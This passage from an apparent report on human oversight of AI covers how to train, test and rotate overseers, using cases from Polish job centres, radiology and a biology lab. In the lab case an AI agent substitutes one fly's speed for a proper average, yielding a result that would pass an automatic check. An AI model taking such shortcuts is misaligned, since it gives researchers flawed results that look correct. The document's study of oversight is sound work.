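Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the formal power to change a person's category. But they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to overrule the algorithm, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. The advisers worked with unemployed people every day, so a requirement for practical experience wouldn't have solved these problems.

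Experience can also teach people to put their employer's interests first. EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which 1,400 professionals took part in experiments on AI recommendations for hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that wasn't. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and participants tended to put the company's interests above fairness. An outside supervisor might be freer of such habits, but only if the employer doesn't also judge them by how many cases they approve.

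In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) recommend that organisations using AI agents specify who can halt an agent, cancel its access to other systems or demand a rerun. They also recommend that these organisations count oversight as part of an employee's workload instead of adding it to a job that is already full. Contracts, they write, should give these organisations access to the supplier's records after an incident, so that they don't have to rely on the supplier's goodwill.

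Oversight can take a surprising amount of time. Passi and Singh describe a case in which researchers asked a system of five agents which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. An overseer reading 240 words a minute would need about half an hour to read them, though a person could answer the question with a list of the birthplaces and a map.

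Passi and Singh also want organisations to identify what expertise the work requires, and a case from their fieldwork in a biology laboratory shows why. Scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average those figures across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. The result would have passed an automatic check because it fell within the allowed margin, though the lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong."

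The agent was right by luck. If three flies move at 8, 10 and 12 millimetres a second, the middle speed equals the average, 10. If the fastest fly had moved at 15, the average would have been 11, but the middle speed would still have been 10.

Somebody who knew the laboratory's methods had to notice the shortcut, or at least write down the rule against it. Once the rule existed, an outsider who could read the agent's code might have checked whether the agent followed it. On another task, the same researcher used a plot of the flies' leg positions as a quick test. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. Almost anyone could learn to check that. But if the agent shifted every label by one video frame, the plot would still look plausible. An overseer would need to know that the programming languages Python and MATLAB start counting from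 different numbers to look for that error.

### What each kind of training can do

The EDPS recommends that employers teach overseers how the system works, show them cases where it failed, and explain whether a missed problem or a false alarm does more harm. It also recommends adapting the training to what each person already knows. Employers have several options beyond such a course, and their costs differ widely.

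An overseer who has learned the task can work out the right answer without the AI, and may be able to take over from it. The evidence that this helps is indirect. In Shen and Tamkin's study, developers who had learned a new library without AI scored higher on questions about checking code. In Kim's study, false marks didn't mislead the most experienced radiologists. Neither study compared overseers who had first learned the task with overseers who hadn't.

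Training a radiologist takes years, but a course in recognising bleeds would take far less time. If the safety officer read 2,000 old scans with known diagnoses and spent ten minutes on each, including feedback, he would need about 333 hours, or just over eight working weeks. That might be enough training for someone who only has to refer doubtful scans to a radiologist, but the hospital would have to test him to find out.

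**Regular work without AI.** People keep a skill by using it, which is why Bainbridge wanted operators to control the plant by hand for part of every shift. The studies of pilots and colonoscopies give some reason to worry about skill loss, but they don't show how much practice would prevent it. Working without AI may also harm patients, since a radiologist could miss a bleed that the system would have caught. The hospital can avoid this by having her record her diagnosis first and then showing her the system's answer before she sends the report.

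**Judging before seeing the AI's answer.** A radiologist who records her diagnosis before seeing the system's also has an opinion of her own to compare with it. Having one seemed to make the doctors in Xu's experiment less deferential to the AI. EDPS suggests this order for work that isn't urgent. The hospital would also get a record of how often the system led a radiologist to change a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

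Suppose this measure adds three minutes per scan. A radiologist who reads 60 scans a day would need three more hours, which no department could spare. Doing it for one scan in ten would take 18 minutes a day and would also count as practice without AI. The hospital would have to choose those scans before the system reordered the queue, because a scan's move to the top would reveal the system's assessment. The measure is useless for an officer who can't read scans, since his first answer would be a guess.

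Airport security staff look at X-ray images of bags for hours and rarely see a weapon. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into the images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught or missed each one. According to EDPS, this keeps people attentive and helps them learn, though EDPS gives no figures.

A hospital could similarly plant errors in the reports its radiologists check. If a radiologist checks 1,000 reports a month and 10 are wrong, adding 20 reports with planted errors would raise the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 34. She would get feedback on every planted error, whereas she may never hear about a real one she missed. Judging by the Berlin experiments, this would work only for the kinds of failure the hospital plants.

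Another radiologist would have to prepare the errors and make them resemble the system's own. The hospital should use copies of old scans, so that no planted error can end up in a patient's record. The worry about workplace surveillance applies here too.

An overseer who will never do the task can still learn, through long contact with practitioners, what they worry about and whom to ask. Collins's example suggests this can work, though it took him about ten years and he never had to find a planted mistake.

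Spending half a day a week with the radiologists would take about a tenth of the safety officer's working time. The radiologists would lose less time, because he could join meetings they already hold about missed findings. But long contact conflicts with another safeguard. EDPS reports a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to limit overseers' terms or rotate them, so that they don't become too loyal to the institution. A hospital that replaced its officer every two years would lose most of what he had learned from the radiologists. It could instead rotate the people who audit him.

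### Career history or a measured catch rate

Employers usually choose overseers by their licences and years of experience. This saves money because somebody else has already trained and examined them. A long career also exposes people to rare cases that no test designer would think to include.

Career history is weak evidence of how well a particular person checks an AI system. Even the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study often failed to correct the AI's wrong suggestions, and a licence doesn't show whether its holder has since lost some of the skill.

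A hospital could instead give candidates a set of AI outputs with known errors and measure how many errors they catch. It would also have to count false alarms and score each kind of error separately.

Chance makes short tests unreliable. Suppose the hospital wants overseers who catch at least 80 percent of errors, and it passes anyone who finds 16 out of 20. Someone with a true catch rate of 70 percent would pass about 24 percent of the time, and someone with a true rate of 80 percent would fail about 37 percent of the time. With 100 errors and a pass mark of 80, the weaker candidate would pass only about 2 percent of the time. The 80 percent candidate would still fail quite often, so the hospital should set the pass mark somewhat below the standard it wants.

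A test with 100 errors takes a long time if the errors are to be realistically rare. Even if one output in ten were wrong, far more than in the hospital's daily work, the candidate would have to check 1,000 outputs, which would take about 33 hours at two minutes each. Planting errors in normal work would provide the same information over several months, without taking anyone away from the job for a week.

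*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a similar choice for regulators, who could use anything from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that an overseer attended a course and has a stop button, but not that they would notice an error. A good test result would presumably count as evidence of competence under the AI Act, but under a law like SB 1120, an unlicensed person with a perfect score still couldn't make the decision.

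The right qualification also depends on the overseer's duty. If she corrects the system's reports, the hospital could require a radiologist's licence and a good measured rate of catching errors. The licence matters because tests can't include every rare condition. If she must take over from the system, the hospital should also have her read scans without it from time to time, since someone may catch the system's errors well and still be slow or unreliable alone.

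The safety officer needs a different test. The hospital could give him several months of old dashboard figures, some with a planted jump in alerts or a gradual rise in overrides, and see which changes he notices, how quickly, and whether he refers them to the right person. A radiologist with thirty years' experience might well do worse on it than he does. Both should retake their tests after a major update, because the new version may make different mistakes.
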